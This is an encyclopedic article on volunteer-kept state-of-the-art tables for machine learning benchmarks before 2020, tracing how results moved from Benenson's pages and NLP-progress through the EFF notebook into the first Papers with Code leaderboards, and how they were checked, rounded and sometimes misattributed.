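# Crowdsourced state-of-the-art tables for machine learning benchmarks before 2020

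## What a state-of-the-art table is and why people began keeping them

A state-of-the-art table is a public list of published scores on one machine learning task, usually with the best score at the top. Machine learning programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers measure progress with scores, such as how many pictures in a standard collection a method names correctly. These scores were scattered across thousands of papers, so in the 2010s volunteers and small teams began gathering them on web pages that anyone could help correct or extend. Rodrigo Benenson kept the main pages for images. Sebastian Ruder opened NLP-progress, a repository for natural language processing (NLP, the handling of human language by computers), in June 2018. The website Papers with Code followed in early 2019 with tables it called leaderboards.

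### Benchmarks, test sets and metrics

A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and metric on which researchers score competing systems. In the benchmark MNIST, the task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small grey image of handwriting. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, provides a training set of 60,000 images, from which a system learns, and a test set of 10,000, on which its makers measure it. The two sets must not overlap, because a system can memorise its training examples, and a perfect score on those would not show how well it reads new digits. No writer's digits appear in both sets. Half of each set comes from tidy digits written by Census Bureau employees, which the US standards institute NIST meant for training, and half from messier digits written by high-school students, which NIST meant for testing.

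CIFAR-10 follows the same plan with colour photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, each showing one of ten things, such as a frog, a ship or a truck. The images are so small that people find them hard too, and Benenson's *Classification datasets results* lists human accuracy as 94%.

The metric is the number that sums up performance on the test set. Thoma, in *State of the Art in ML*, defines the two usual ones for image classification:

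accuracy = correct answers ÷ test examples

error = 1 − accuracy

A system that misreads 21 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits has an error of 0.21%, or an accuracy of 99.79%. Benenson's pages list MNIST by error and CIFAR-10 by accuracy, so a lower number is better for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. Thoma puts a plus or a minus sign beside each metric to show whether higher or lower is better.

The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score published on a benchmark up to a given date. In June 2012, a committee of 35 neural networks that pooled their answers held the MNIST record, with an error of 0.23%. A year later, a method called DropConnect lowered the record to 0.21%.

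Every score also depends on a protocol, the conditions under which researchers obtained it. The protocol includes the training data, the split between training and test examples, and whether the researchers added altered copies of the training images (augmentation), combined several networks (ensembling) or averaged over several versions of each test image. These choices can change a score substantially. Krizhevsky's page reports 18% error for a baseline neural network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and 11% with it. On MNIST, adding distorted digits to the training set reduced the error of LeCun and colleagues' network LeNet-5 from 0.95% to 0.8%.

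### From rows to a record curve

Each row in a table records a score, a method, a paper and sometimes a date. Benenson's top row for MNIST lists the figure 0.21%, the title "Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect" and the venue, the conference ICML 2013. Readers can sort the rows by score to find the current best or by date to see the history. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights organisation, built a notebook of dated results in 2017, and five of their CIFAR-10 rows show how sorting by date works. The two right-hand columns give the error calculated from each accuracy and the lowest error so far.

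| Date | Method | Accuracy | Error | Best error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2011 | Hierarchical kernel descriptors | 80.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 16 June 2012 | Multi-column deep neural networks | 88.79% | 11.21% | 11.21% |
| 3 July 2012 | Preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors | 84.4% | 15.6% | 11.21% |
| 14 April 2014 | Network in network | 91.2% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 28 February 2015 | Fractional max-pooling | 96.53% | 3.47% | 3.47% |

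Plotted against the date, the last column gives the record curve. If row *i* has date *d*ᵢ and error *e*ᵢ, the record at time *t* is

R(*t*) = min { *e*ᵢ : *d*ᵢ ≤ *t* }

The curve steps down when a result beats the best earlier score and otherwise stays flat. The row dated 3 July 2012 does not change it, because a better score already existed. That row comes from the paper that introduced dropout, a training technique that soon became standard, so even a very important paper may not affect the curve.

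Most rows in these tables don't change the curve of record results. The full CIFAR-10 table in Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* has 55 rows, and only nine set the record for their date. The last of the nine is fractional max-pooling, with an error of 3.47%. The 29 later rows, which run to July 2017, leave the curve flat. But Thoma's page lists a 2017 paper with an error of 2.72%, so at least the end of that flat stretch reflects a missing row, not a lack of progress.

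### Who computes the score

Some benchmarks have an organiser who does the scoring. The best-known is the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in recognising 1,000 categories of object in photographs, which began in 2010. The organisers publish the test images but withhold the labels. Each team sends its predictions to a server, and the organisers announce the results when the competition closes (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). SQuAD is a reading test with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia articles, each with an answer that is a stretch of the article's own text (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016, *SQuAD*). Its organisers withhold the test questions as well as the answers, so a team hands in its program and the organisers run it on the test set (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017, *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question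 Answering Dataset with CodaLab*).

Under either arrangement a team can hardly misreport its score. The organisers have to limit submissions because each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and a team that submits often enough can tune its system to them. ImageNet (2015) announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times in under six months, against a limit of two submissions a week. Eckersley and Nasser's ImageNet table lists Baidu's paper *Deep Image* at 4.58% error, with "withdrawn" in place of the method's name.

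MNIST and CIFAR-10 have no such gatekeeper. Anyone can download the test labels along with the images, so researchers score their own systems and print the result in a paper. Someone then has to copy the number into a public table. LeCun and colleagues did this for MNIST for a while, and their page lists results from 12.0% error for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for the 35-network committee. Volunteers did the copying for other tables, including Benenson's pages, NLP-progress and the first Papers with Code leaderboards, which were largely compiled by hand.

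A third place to find scores side by side is the comparison table inside a research paper, where researchers compare their own method with rivals and cite a paper for each. Such tables quickly became common. In *Automated Early Leaderboard Generation From Comparative Tables*, Singh, Sarkar and colleagues (2018) found that the average number of citations inside tables in a paper on the preprint server arXiv rose from zero in 2005 to 0.40 in 2011 and 4.06 in 2017. They tried to build rankings from these tables automatically, treating each comparison as a match in a tournament where most teams never meet. The results were noisy because two tables might use different datasets or experimental conditions, and software often misread the numbers. Singh and colleagues discarded every comparison in which one paper appeared to beat another by more than 100%, because fewer than 0.5% of the pairs in four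 human-made leaderboards differed by that much.

### Why volunteers began to copy scores

Authors choose which methods appear in their own comparison tables, and a weak selection can make a new method look better than it is. Benenson started his pages in response to this problem. On the front page, *Who is the best at X*, he explained that he was frustrated at seeing "too many papers omit the best performing methods". With a public list, a reviewer or reader could quickly spot a missing method.

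Ruder had the same worry about language. In the post that launched NLP-progress, *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, he pointed to ten language modelling papers submitted to the 2018 ICLR conference. All ten used the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word. The best baseline used for comparison varied dramatically across the papers. Ruder hoped that an accessible list would make weak baselines, including accidental ones, harder to justify.

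His main concern, though, was for newcomers. Specialists tend to know which datasets matter and which method leads, while someone moving from tutorials to research has to work this out paper by paper. One learner described the problem in a forum post, *Finding State of the art results for a problem*. They had been sorting the well-known Reuters collection of news articles into categories but could not find the best result anyone had reached, so they could not tell whether their own result was good or whether the problem was already solved.

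Ordinary academic search was little help. Singh and colleagues took a human-made leaderboard of 26 papers on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image with the object it belongs to) and searched for the topic on Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. Each engine returned seven of the 26 papers in its top fifty results. Singh and colleagues argue that both engines rely on citation counts, which a recent record-holder has had little time to build up. Hand-kept lists are also delayed, because somebody must notice a new paper, check it and add it.

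### The smaller lists

Other people kept similar tables before Benenson and Ruder or at the same time. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for language processing, hosts a wiki with a section of results that users edit and no single person maintains. ACL wiki's *State of the art* names 24 language tasks, of which 12 are only stubs. Ruder complained in 2018 that nobody maintained it and that contributing was awkward. Hao Wooi Lim kept a table of CIFAR-10 results on a blog from February 2011, and Benenson credits that blog as his inspiration. For speech recognition, according to Ecosyste.ms' *wer_are_we*, the list of that name began with the GitHub user syhw in August 2015. The name is a pun on word error rate, the field's usual metric, and the list, *WER are we*, credits Benenson's site, which was also called "Are we there yet?". Martin Thoma's page,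 first published in February 2017, covers machine learning from image classification to the game of Go and gives a single best score for each dataset.

The most ambitious was RedditSota, which aimed to cover every machine learning problem and every dataset. It dates to November 2017, according to Star History's page on *RedditSota/state-of-the-art-result-for-machine-learning-problems* (2026). Its founder asked for help on the Reddit forum r/MachineLearning, requesting the paper, dataset, metric, source code and year for each result. Badrinath forwarded the message to a research mailing list.

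These lists drew on one another. Krizhevsky's page referred readers to Benenson's for CIFAR-10 results, and Eckersley and Nasser wrote software to import Benenson's tables into their notebook. Few of the lists lasted. According to a notice on EFF's *AI Progress Measurement (Archived)*, the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. *LEGOBench* (2024) describes both it and Ruder's list as dormant.

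### Four questions about a hand-copied table

A table's completeness is the share of the results belonging in it that it contains. *Efficient Performance Tracking* (2024) reports that a large portion of community-contributed leaderboards are incomplete and that some contain incorrect information, and it presents a manually curated set of leaderboards as a remedy.

A row in a state-of-the-art table is accurate if it correctly repeats what its paper reports, with the right dataset, metric and date. Benenson checked every entry once and warned that he might have made mistakes. Two accurate rows are comparable only if the experiments behind them followed the same protocol. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) includes comparable conditions, such as the same task, dataset and metric, in its definition of a leaderboard. Results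 can share all three and still not be comparable. In part-of-speech tagging, where a system labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, early papers divided the Wall Street Journal articles of the Penn Treebank in various ways. According to the ACL wiki page *POS Tagging (State of the art)*, most work since 2002 trains on sections 0–18 and tests on sections 22–24. On the discussion page, *Talk:POS Tagging (State of the art)*, a volunteer objected that one listed paper, by Huang, Xu and Yu, did not seem to use the same sections as the others, so its results did not belong beside theirs.

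A table has selection bias when some results are more likely than others to be included. Timmer and colleagues note that most software for extracting leaderboard rows keeps only the top result from each paper, which leaves out negative results and second-best methods. Volunteers also had reasons to favour good scores. The ACL wiki invited researchers to display their own results, and those with record scores had more to display.

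Eckersley and Nasser compiled their tables because EFF wanted to understand the likely implications of AI. To show a long-run trend, a table needs past records as well as current ones, with correct dates and roughly similar protocols from year to year. In their MNIST table, every row before 2012 except one is dated 1 July, apparently because they knew only the paper's year, so the early records may be misdated by up to half a year.

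## How the image classification pages and NLP-progress were kept

Benenson and Ruder both relied on volunteers to send in results. Benenson collected them through a web form and checked each one himself. Ruder stored his tables in a public repository, where anyone could edit a copy and ask him to accept the change.

### Benenson's form and tables

Benenson was a computer vision researcher who mainly studied pedestrian detection. On his home page, *I do research*, he described the tables as a "mini-site" with crowd-sourced results and invited readers to send comments. Every classification table ended with a link to a form for reporting errors or missing papers. Benenson welcomed old results as well as new ones, and on *Who is the best at X* he thanked his "dozens of contributors".

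That front page covers 20 datasets in five areas of computer vision, including detection (finding the objects in a picture) and pose estimation (locating a person's limbs). Eleven have a table of collected results, with 215 rows in total, 165 of them in the five classification tables. The last two columns below give the number of rows by the year listed with the venue.

| Dataset | Images | Metric | Rows | Rows from 2015 | Rows from 2016 |
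|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | error | 50 | 17 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs, 10 classes | accuracy | 49 | 24 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs, 100 classes | accuracy | 31 | 18 | 1 |
| STL-10 | larger photographs, 96 by 96 pixels | accuracy | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| SVHN | house numbers from Google Street View | error | 17 | 8 | 1 |

Two of the 165 rows are estimates of human performance. For ImageNet, Benenson linked to an external page of results instead of collecting rows. Eight other datasets, most of them for pedestrian detection, also have an entry on the front page but no count of results.

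### What a row contained

*Classification datasets results* has four columns, headed Result, Method, Venue and Details. The Method column gives the paper's title, so a reader often has to open the paper to find out what kind of system it describes. The Venue column gives a conference, a journal or arXiv, with a year. The Details column opens a note if somebody wrote one.

A page on another person's site, *databases for AI*, appears to be a copy of the data file behind the tables. It contains all 50 MNIST rows from Benenson's published table, with the same titles and scores. Each record has up to seven fields: dataset, paper title, year, venue, result, a link to the paper and "additional information".

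The file has no field for an exact date. Because 24 of the 49 CIFAR-10 rows share the year 2015, anyone who wants a record curve has to look up the order of those papers elsewhere. The file also has no fields for source code or the protocol, so contributors could record the training data, the augmentation or the number of networks only in the note. On the published pages, 28 of the 50 MNIST rows and 35 of the 49 CIFAR-10 rows have notes. Some are very informative. According to the note on fractional max-pooling, the top CIFAR-10 row, its 96.53% comes from 100 passes over each test image, and a single pass gives 95.5%. The top MNIST row, DropConnect, has no note.

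People typed the fields as free text, so a small slip could keep a result out of the published table. The record for *All you need is a good init*, with an error of 0.38%, has a space after the dataset name "MNIST". It is the only MNIST record in the file that doesn't appear in the table, probably because the software grouped rows by exact name and treated this one as a separate dataset. The file also has a row for COIL-100, a dataset with no table on the site.

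The notes also give some idea of the checking. On one detection result, somebody wrote that there "seem to be no paper about this work", only slides from a workshop. Another note explains that the table rounds a paper's 35.99 to 36.0. These remarks read like a reviewer's, probably Benenson's, though the file doesn't record who wrote them. For STL-10, a contributor first entered a paper at 56.5% and noted that training on extra video gave 61%. The 61% result later got its own row, so one paper now accounts for two of the 18 results.

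Benenson did not require results to be published. Of the 49 CIFAR-10 rows, 17 list arXiv as the venue and two are marked "unpublished". One of the unpublished rows is a blog post with code, and the other is the human score of 94%, a rough estimate by one person who had labelled 400 images.

### When the image pages stopped

Benenson's tables grew fastest just before they stopped growing. Of the 165 classification rows, 71 are dated 2015, more than for any other year, and only five are dated 2016. Those five come from two papers, both of which had appeared as preprints in autumn 2015.

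The links in the data file narrow this down further, because arXiv numbers its preprints by year and month. The newest preprint in the file is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, from December 2015. Contributors could have added older papers after that, and some of the last records in the file are for papers from 2003 to 2012, but they probably wouldn't have done so for long without also adding new ones. Benenson's home page fits the same date, since its newest publications are from 2016 and he described one paper for that summer's CVPR, a major computer vision conference, as still being prepared for print. Updates to the tables therefore probably ended in the first months of 2016.

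Benenson posted no notice that the pages had closed, and the links to the form stayed up. A visitor who didn't look at the years could easily have mistaken 96.53% for the current CIFAR-10 record long afterwards. Eckersley and Nasser merged Benenson's data into their own notebook in 2017, more than a year after the last additions.

### How NLP-progress took in a result

Ruder created NLP-progress on 22 June 2018 on GitHub, a website where people store files and edit them together. GitHub saves each change as a commit, with its author, date and a short description. People without permission to change a repository can edit their own copy, called a fork, and send the owner a pull request, a proposal to adopt the edit. The owner can then accept (merge) the change, ask for corrections or close the request.

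In the launch post, *Tracking the Progress in Natural Language Processing*, Ruder wrote that he kept the repository as simple as possible to make it easy to maintain and contribute to. Each task has its own text file in Markdown, which separates table columns with vertical bars. To add a result, a contributor clicks the edit button on the file, types one line, checks the preview and proposes the change, all in a web browser. The contributor is also responsible for keeping the table sorted, with the best result at the top.

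The rules for NLP-progress are on the repository's front page, *Tracking Progress in Natural Language Processing*. "Results reported in published papers are preferred", though "an exception may be made for influential preprints". Ruder didn't define "influential", so the reviewer had to judge each case. In an early copy, preserved by a fork made after only 45 commits, Ruder explained that the rule was meant to "minimize noise" and keep the maintenance manageable. At that time he also asked contributors to name the publication venue in their pull requests. Benenson's top CIFAR-10 row would have needed the exception under this rule, because its listed venue is arXiv.

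NLP-progress also accepted a dataset only if researchers had already tested a system on it in some published paper other than the dataset's own. Anyone adding a dataset had to describe the task, the evaluation setting and the metric, show an annotated example, and fill in at least two results, including the state of the art. By contrast, Benenson's pages gave only a line or two about most datasets.

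The standard table in NLP-progress has columns for the model, the score, the paper and the code. Like Benenson's, it has no column for an exact date. The code column, added early to make results easier to reproduce, is missing from the copy with 45 commits but was there by the 79th commit. Contributors label the link "Official" if it leads to an official implementation and "Link" otherwise, and they may leave the cell empty.

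NLP-progress describes the evaluation setting once for each dataset, whereas contributors to Benenson's pages could attach a note to a single row. A shared description works well if every paper follows it, but the standard columns leave little room to mark a paper that doesn't. Ruder's to-do list in 2018 included adding more detail on the evaluation setup of each task.

### Linking to leaderboards that already existed

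Ruder decided from the start that if a task already had a regularly maintained public leaderboard, NLP-progress would point readers to it rather than copy it. His examples were the reading comprehension test SQuAD and SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Benenson had done the same with ImageNet.

Linking to results instead of copying them saved volunteers from retyping numbers and kept readers from seeing out-of-date copies. It also meant that the benchmarks with the most carefully controlled scores could have no rows in NLP-progress. This matters little to a person, who can follow the link, but the tables contain no scores for a program to collect, so anyone building a larger database from NLP-progress would have to fetch those results separately.

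### From tables to YAML and back

For part of 2018, Ruder tried to make the tables easier for computers to use. He began moving the results from Markdown tables into YAML files, which label each piece of data, much like the data file behind Benenson's pages. A fork of NLP-progress with 271 commits preserves his explanation that YAML was more flexible and would let him highlight extra attributes of a result and later draw charts from the data.

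Contributors who edited a YAML file could no longer see the finished table in GitHub's preview. Even to check a single added number, they had to install the programming language Ruby and two further tools, download the repository and run a copy of the website on their own computer.

According to an archived copy of NLP-progress from June 2020, the project converted the remaining YAML files back to Markdown tables on 25 October 2018. The same commit moved the instructions for running the website into a separate file. The commit's short description gives no reason for the change, but it let people contribute in a browser again, as Ruder had originally wanted.

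On 15 January 2019 NLP-progress added another way to make its results machine-readable, a contributor's script that reads the Markdown tables and writes the tasks, descriptions and scores to a single file in JSON, a standard format for exchanging data. According to the project's instructions, a user can export one file, one language or several folders at once. Volunteers could keep editing simple tables, and other projects could load the results without retyping them. The script depends on people formatting their tables consistently.

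### How much work volunteers did

By 30 March 2025 the repository had 805 commits and 482 merged pull requests, according to RepositoryStats' *sebastianruder / NLP-progress*. The catalogue page Ecosyste.ms' *nlp-progress* lists 307 people who made commits, although a few appear twice under different email addresses. Ruder made the most commits, 42, or about 6% of the 657 in Ecosyste.ms' count, which seems to leave out merges. Piotr Migdał made 17 and Jonathan Kummerfeld 15. Most of the names listed, 182 of the 307, have a single commit each.

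These occasional contributors widened the collection. In the autumn of 2018 all the datasets were in English except Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences in many languages. By June 2020 the repository had sections for 11 languages, including Portuguese (added in October 2019), Nepali (November 2019) and Bengali (April 2020). It now has 15, and the English section covers 39 tasks. Coverage depended on who contributed. For example, Vietnamese has seven task pages, and an account named Vietnamese CoreNLP made ten commits. Only four contributors made more.

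Activity was highest at the beginning. Judging by its instructions, the fork with 271 commits dates from between 29 August and 25 October 2018, so about a third of all the commits came in the first four months. The pace fell afterwards, and the table estimates how many new pull requests and issues (questions or reports of problems) arrived each month. GitHub numbers both in one sequence, and the estimates use numbers that appear next to dated commits.

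| Period | New items | Items per month, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2018 to 15 January 2019 | 186 | 27 |
| 15 January to 23 October 2019 | 180 | 20 |
| 23 October 2019 to 7 June 2020 | 97 | 13 |
| 7 June 2020 to September 2024 | 186 | 4 |

The monthly figures are approximate because they use commit dates, and some pull requests will have waited before someone merged them. The decline is far too large for this to matter much. RepositoryStats counts only 34 commits from January 2022 to March 2025.

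Late contributions were also uneven across tasks. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / sebastianruder/NLP-progress issues and pull requests* lists 12 pull requests, numbered 636 to 647, from roughly the last year and a half of activity. Three have titles about grammatical error correction (fixing mistakes in a learner's writing, for example), and three edit the front page. Most other tasks had no new results in that period. A reader in 2024 could have found a fairly recent table for one task and a table several years old for another on the same site.

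### Two designs and their maintainers

Contributors could use Benenson's form without an account or any knowledge of GitHub. A pull request took them somewhat more effort, but it put the new row in its place in the table, so the reviewer only had to compare the row with the paper and approve it.

In both systems, contributions went through a person before reaching the table. StateOfTheArt.ai, a crowdsourced rival, shows what could happen with weaker management. The blog post *Tracking the States-of-the-Art for Deep Learning Tasks* (January 2019) listed duplicates on that site: two entries for ImageNet, two for a collection of recorded telephone calls, and four columns for word error rate under three names. The post was announcing a competing list, so its author had a reason to pick bad examples, but the duplicates are specific enough to take seriously. Benenson used one name for each dataset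 almost everywhere, but the stray space in "MNIST" shows how easily a second name could slip in.

Benenson checked each entry himself, once. On NLP-progress, Ecosyste.ms found an approving review for 29 of the 30 most recent changes it examined in August 2025. The project hadn't turned on the GitHub setting that makes such reviews compulsory, so they were voluntary. Review didn't catch every error. An issue from about 2021 reporting wrong scores in the information extraction table was still open in September 2024. Pull requests took an average of 74 days to close in Ecosyste.ms' incomplete sample of 168, though a few long-neglected ones could have raised that average.

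The two collections differ most in how much of their history survives. Benenson's pages show only their latest state, not when a row was added or whether anyone corrected it. The best clue to how the tables grew is the order of the rows in the copied data file. GitHub kept every version of every NLP-progress table, with the name of the person who changed it, so it is possible to look up the results that Ruder's readers saw in, say, March 2020. Forks preserved further copies, which is why the short-lived YAML experiment is still easy to follow.

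Neither design solved the problem of a maintainer who turns to other things. When Benenson stopped checking entries, nobody else could publish them, and his tables ended within a few months of their busiest year. NLP-progress instead slowed over several years, because paper authors kept sending in their own results and somebody kept accepting them. But accepting them seems to have depended on one person. Ecosyste.ms lists Ruder as the only maintainer and shows no active maintainers. The last push to the repository was on 28 July 2024, and two pull requests were still waiting the following March.

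By then, keyphrase extraction, the task of picking out the most important phrases in a text, had its own page but was still on the wish list of missing tasks. Some contributors had also begun to doubt the format. Around 2023, Leshem Choshen, who had made two commits, opened an issue titled "Tasks are not the right measure anymore", which was still open in September 2024.

According to Star History, another 11 GitHub users starred (bookmarked) NLP-progress in the week to 15 March 2026, but nobody pushed a change or closed an issue.

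## The first Papers with Code leaderboards and the rows they inherited

Papers with Code began in 2018 as a website that linked machine learning papers to their code. In early February 2019, about seven months after Ruder opened NLP-progress, the site added tables of the best published results, called leaderboards. The site's own annotators supplied most of the first data, and its software gathered more from six public collections. One of these was the EFF notebook, where Eckersley and Nasser had already included Benenson's image results.

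### The launch

Papers with Code belonged to Atlas ML, a startup founded by Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor. The profile *atlas ml*, on the website of the startup investor Entrepreneur First, describes Stojnic as an early core Wikipedia developer and Taylor as a former machine learning engineer in sports betting and finance. The listing *Papers with Code* (2019), on the product launch site Product Hunt, gives 3 February 2019 as the launch date.

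The leaderboards opened on a larger scale than any earlier collection. Tian, in *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features*, reported more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code, while Benenson's front page had 11 tables of results when he stopped adding to it. Because there were fewer leaderboards than tasks, and a popular task such as image classification needs a separate table for each dataset, about half of the tasks or more must have had no table. Tian also put the number of papers on the site at over 60,000, so roughly one in seven came with code.

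### Annotators and volunteers

The first Papers with Code leaderboards were only partly community-driven, although *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) calls the site a community-driven platform from its beginning. According to Tian, most of the site's data came from its own annotation team. By the launch, the team had read the abstracts of more than 1,600 arXiv papers from the last three months of 2018 and sorted them into tasks by hand. Benenson and Ruder had no such staff and depended on volunteers to send them results.

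Volunteers could edit everything on the site, which kept earlier versions much as Wikipedia does. In a Reddit post about the new features, Stojnic invited readers to "join us in annotating and discussing papers". Volunteers had also done much of the work behind the collections that Atlas ML imported, so even a row that no visitor to the site had edited could have come from an unpaid contributor elsewhere.

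Atlas ML put more emphasis on the community and automation than on its annotators. The mission statement quoted in KDnuggets' *State of the art in AI and Machine Learning* describes the project as "best done together with the community and powered by automation". At that time the automation only linked papers to code. The team was still working on software to extract scores from papers, and later added a tool that extracted tables from arXiv papers. People had typed in nearly all the scores in the early 2019 tables.

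Open editing let people correct mistakes, but it also let them add rows that nobody who knew the field would have accepted. A surviving copy of the site's MNIST table lists "CNN Model by Som" with an error of 1.41% and cites *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, a paper about translating text. Somebody called Som had apparently trained a digit classifier and attached it to a well-known title. On NLP-progress, a reviewer could have caught this before it appeared by comparing the row with the paper.

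### How sota-extractor stored a result

Atlas ML collected the existing tables with a program called sota-extractor, which copied tables that other people had made and converted them into one format. The company created the program's public repository on 7 December 2018, about eight weeks before the launch, according to Papers with Code's *The SOTA extractor pipeline* (2018). Stojnic released the program as an installable package in August 2019, with a further version that September (*Automatic SOTA (state-of-the-art) extraction*). Despite its name, the program did not yet extract anything from papers. Its documentation, *sota extractor*, lists that as a future plan.

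The format is a set of records nested inside one another. The table shows how it would hold a single result for MNIST.

| Record | What it contains | MNIST example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | a name, a description, any subtasks and a list of datasets | image classification |
| Dataset | a name, a description, links, any subsets and one results table | MNIST |
| Sota | the names of the metrics and a list of rows | percentage error |
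| SotaRow | a model name, one paper, a date if available, links to code and trained models, and a value for each metric | FLSCNN, 0.37 |

A fifth type of record, Link, holds a title and a web address, and the other records use it to point to code, datasets and original sources. With this structure, a program can start at a task and follow the records to every score for it. Doing the same with Benenson's free-text fields or Ruder's Markdown tables required a special script.

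The rows also gained a field for an exact date, which Benenson's data file and the standard NLP-progress table lacked. Another new field was for links to trained models, so a reader could in principle download a system and test it.

Benenson's contributors could explain a score in a note, as somebody did for the 100 passes behind the fractional max-pooling record, but a SotaRow has no field for notes or the protocol. The site apparently added a small part of this information later, because a surviving copy has a yes-or-no column headed "Extra Data". Contributors did not fill it in reliably. The MNIST row for a model called SEER is marked "No", although the title of its paper states that the model was pretrained on a different collection of images.

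A SotaRow also has room for only one paper, but Eckersley and Nasser had found that some scores need two. In their tables for Atari video games, a score often comes from a paper that re-ran somebody else's algorithm, and they name both papers. For the game Alien, they list the learning algorithm DQN at 3,069 points from its original paper and at 1,620 from a later paper on a rival method. If only the later paper appeared beside the second score, a reader could easily attribute the score to the rival method, and if only the original paper appeared, to the original DQN experiments.

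Finally, the format stores metric names as plain text, so two spellings of one metric could turn into two columns.

### The six sources

Each source had a scraper, a small program that extracts data from a web page or file. The documentation lists a separate command for every source except NLP-progress, and a licence for every source except Cityscapes.

| Source | Contents | Licence listed |
|---|---|---|
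| NLP-progress | hand-collected results for language tasks | MIT |
| EFF notebook | hand-collected and imported results for a small number of tasks | CC-BY-SA-4 |
| SQuAD | the organisers' own leaderboard for reading comprehension, with a hidden test set | CC-BY-SA-4 |
| RedditSota | the best method for tasks across machine learning | Apache-2 |
| SNLI | the dataset's own results page | CC-BY-SA |
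| Cityscapes | the benchmark's own results for labelling every pixel of a street scene | none |

The scraper for NLP-progress is part of NLP-progress itself. Ruder's project accepted the script on 15 January 2019, less than three weeks before the Papers with Code launch. Ruder linked to the SQuAD and SNLI leaderboards instead of copying them, so the script could not supply those results, and Atlas ML collected them from the leaderboards' own pages.

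The six sources obtained their scores in quite different ways. The SQuAD organisers ran each team's program on questions the team had never seen, while a volunteer might have copied a RedditSota score from a paper without running anything. After conversion, both became a SotaRow with the same fields. The format has an optional link to the page a task came from, but no such field for individual rows, so once someone had merged several sources into one table, a reader could no longer tell which rows an organiser had scored.

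The sources also overlapped. Eckersley and Nasser had their own table of SQuAD results, so the same score could reach Papers with Code both through EFF and from the SQuAD leaderboard. Each scraper copied a page as it stood on the day somebody ran it. If Ruder's contributors later corrected a score, the old figure would stay in Atlas ML's copy until somebody reran the script or fixed the row by hand.

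Papers with Code acknowledged on its data download page that part of the data came from these sources. It did not mark which part, so identifying it requires comparing the rows.

### From Benenson to EFF to Papers with Code

Many of Benenson's rows reached Papers with Code through EFF, although his site is not among the six sources. Eckersley and Nasser imported them with a scraper named awty, after his site's other title, "Are we there yet?". The scraper imported the image classification tables almost in full, but the notebook's log shows it skipping 34 object detection results, all scored in mean average precision, a metric it apparently could not yet handle. It read five pose estimation results, but the notebook lists these too as not yet imported.

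People at EFF then edited the imported data by hand. Their MNIST table has 50 rows, as Benenson's does, and 49 of them are for the same papers. EFF dropped the bottom row of *Classification datasets results*, a paper listed with an error of 14.53% when the next-worst had 1.5%. EFF's table also includes *All you need is a good init*, which a stray space had kept out of Benenson's published table. Of the 49 shared rows, 48 have the same score. EFF also gave each row a date and, in most cases, a short name for the method, because Benenson's pages had only paper titles.

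One of those short names, "FLSCNN", makes the next step easy to follow. *Enhanced Image Classification With a Fast-Learning Shallow Convolutional Neural Network* (McDonnell and Vladusich, March 2015) describes a network in which only the last layer learns. Its first layer uses fixed image filters, a later layer has random weights, and a single least-squares calculation sets the final weights, so training on an ordinary computer takes minutes where deep networks could need hours. The paper reports an error of 0.37% on MNIST. Its abstract calls the method only a "neural network architecture and training method", and Benenson listed the paper under its title. The name "FLSCNN" appears in EFF's table and is evidently an abbreviation of the last words of the title.

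The same invented name, FLSCNN, appears in copies of the later Papers with Code table. Papers With Code 2, a community site that takes its data from the archive of the original, according to its footer, lists FLSCNN with an error of 0.4% in *Image Classification on MNIST*. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on mnist* has the same name and figure. An annotator working from the paper would have found 0.37% in the abstract and would have been unlikely to invent the same abbreviation.

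The rest of the table fits this explanation. Both copies contain 25 of EFF's 50 rows, all with exactly EFF's names. In two of them, EFF had no short name and used the paper's full title instead, such as "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples". Here are six of the rows at each stage, with the error in per cent.

| EFF's name for the method | Benenson | EFF | Copies of Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
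| BNM NiN | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Fractional MP | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.3 |
| C-SVDDNet | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| MIM | 0.31 | 0.35 ± 0.03 | 0.4 |
| FLSCNN | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| Fitnet-LSUV-SVM | missing | 0.38 | 0.4 |

MIM is the only shared row whose score EFF changed. EFF also added a margin of ± 0.03, which suggests that somebody there had looked at the paper again. Benenson's 0.31 would have rounded to 0.3, but EFF's 0.35 rounds to the 0.4 in the copies. This row and the one missing from Benenson's published table both suggest that the copies came through EFF.

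The copies show 21 of the 25 inherited rows to one decimal place, and 19 of those had two decimals at EFF. The four rows with the lowest errors have two decimals in the copies, perhaps because somebody restored the second one later. Both copies round the same rows, so the rounding probably happened on Papers with Code or during import, though the copies alone don't show which.

On MNIST, most of the difference between methods is in the second decimal of the error rate. An error of 0.37% means 37 misread digits out of 10,000, and 0.4% means 40. Seven inherited rows now tie at 0.4%, although EFF listed them at between 0.35% and 0.40%. The rounding also changed the ranking. People entered later rows with two decimals, so *Augmented Neural ODEs* from 2019, at 0.37%, ranks above C-SVDDNet, which had reached 0.35% four years earlier but is now listed at 0.4%.

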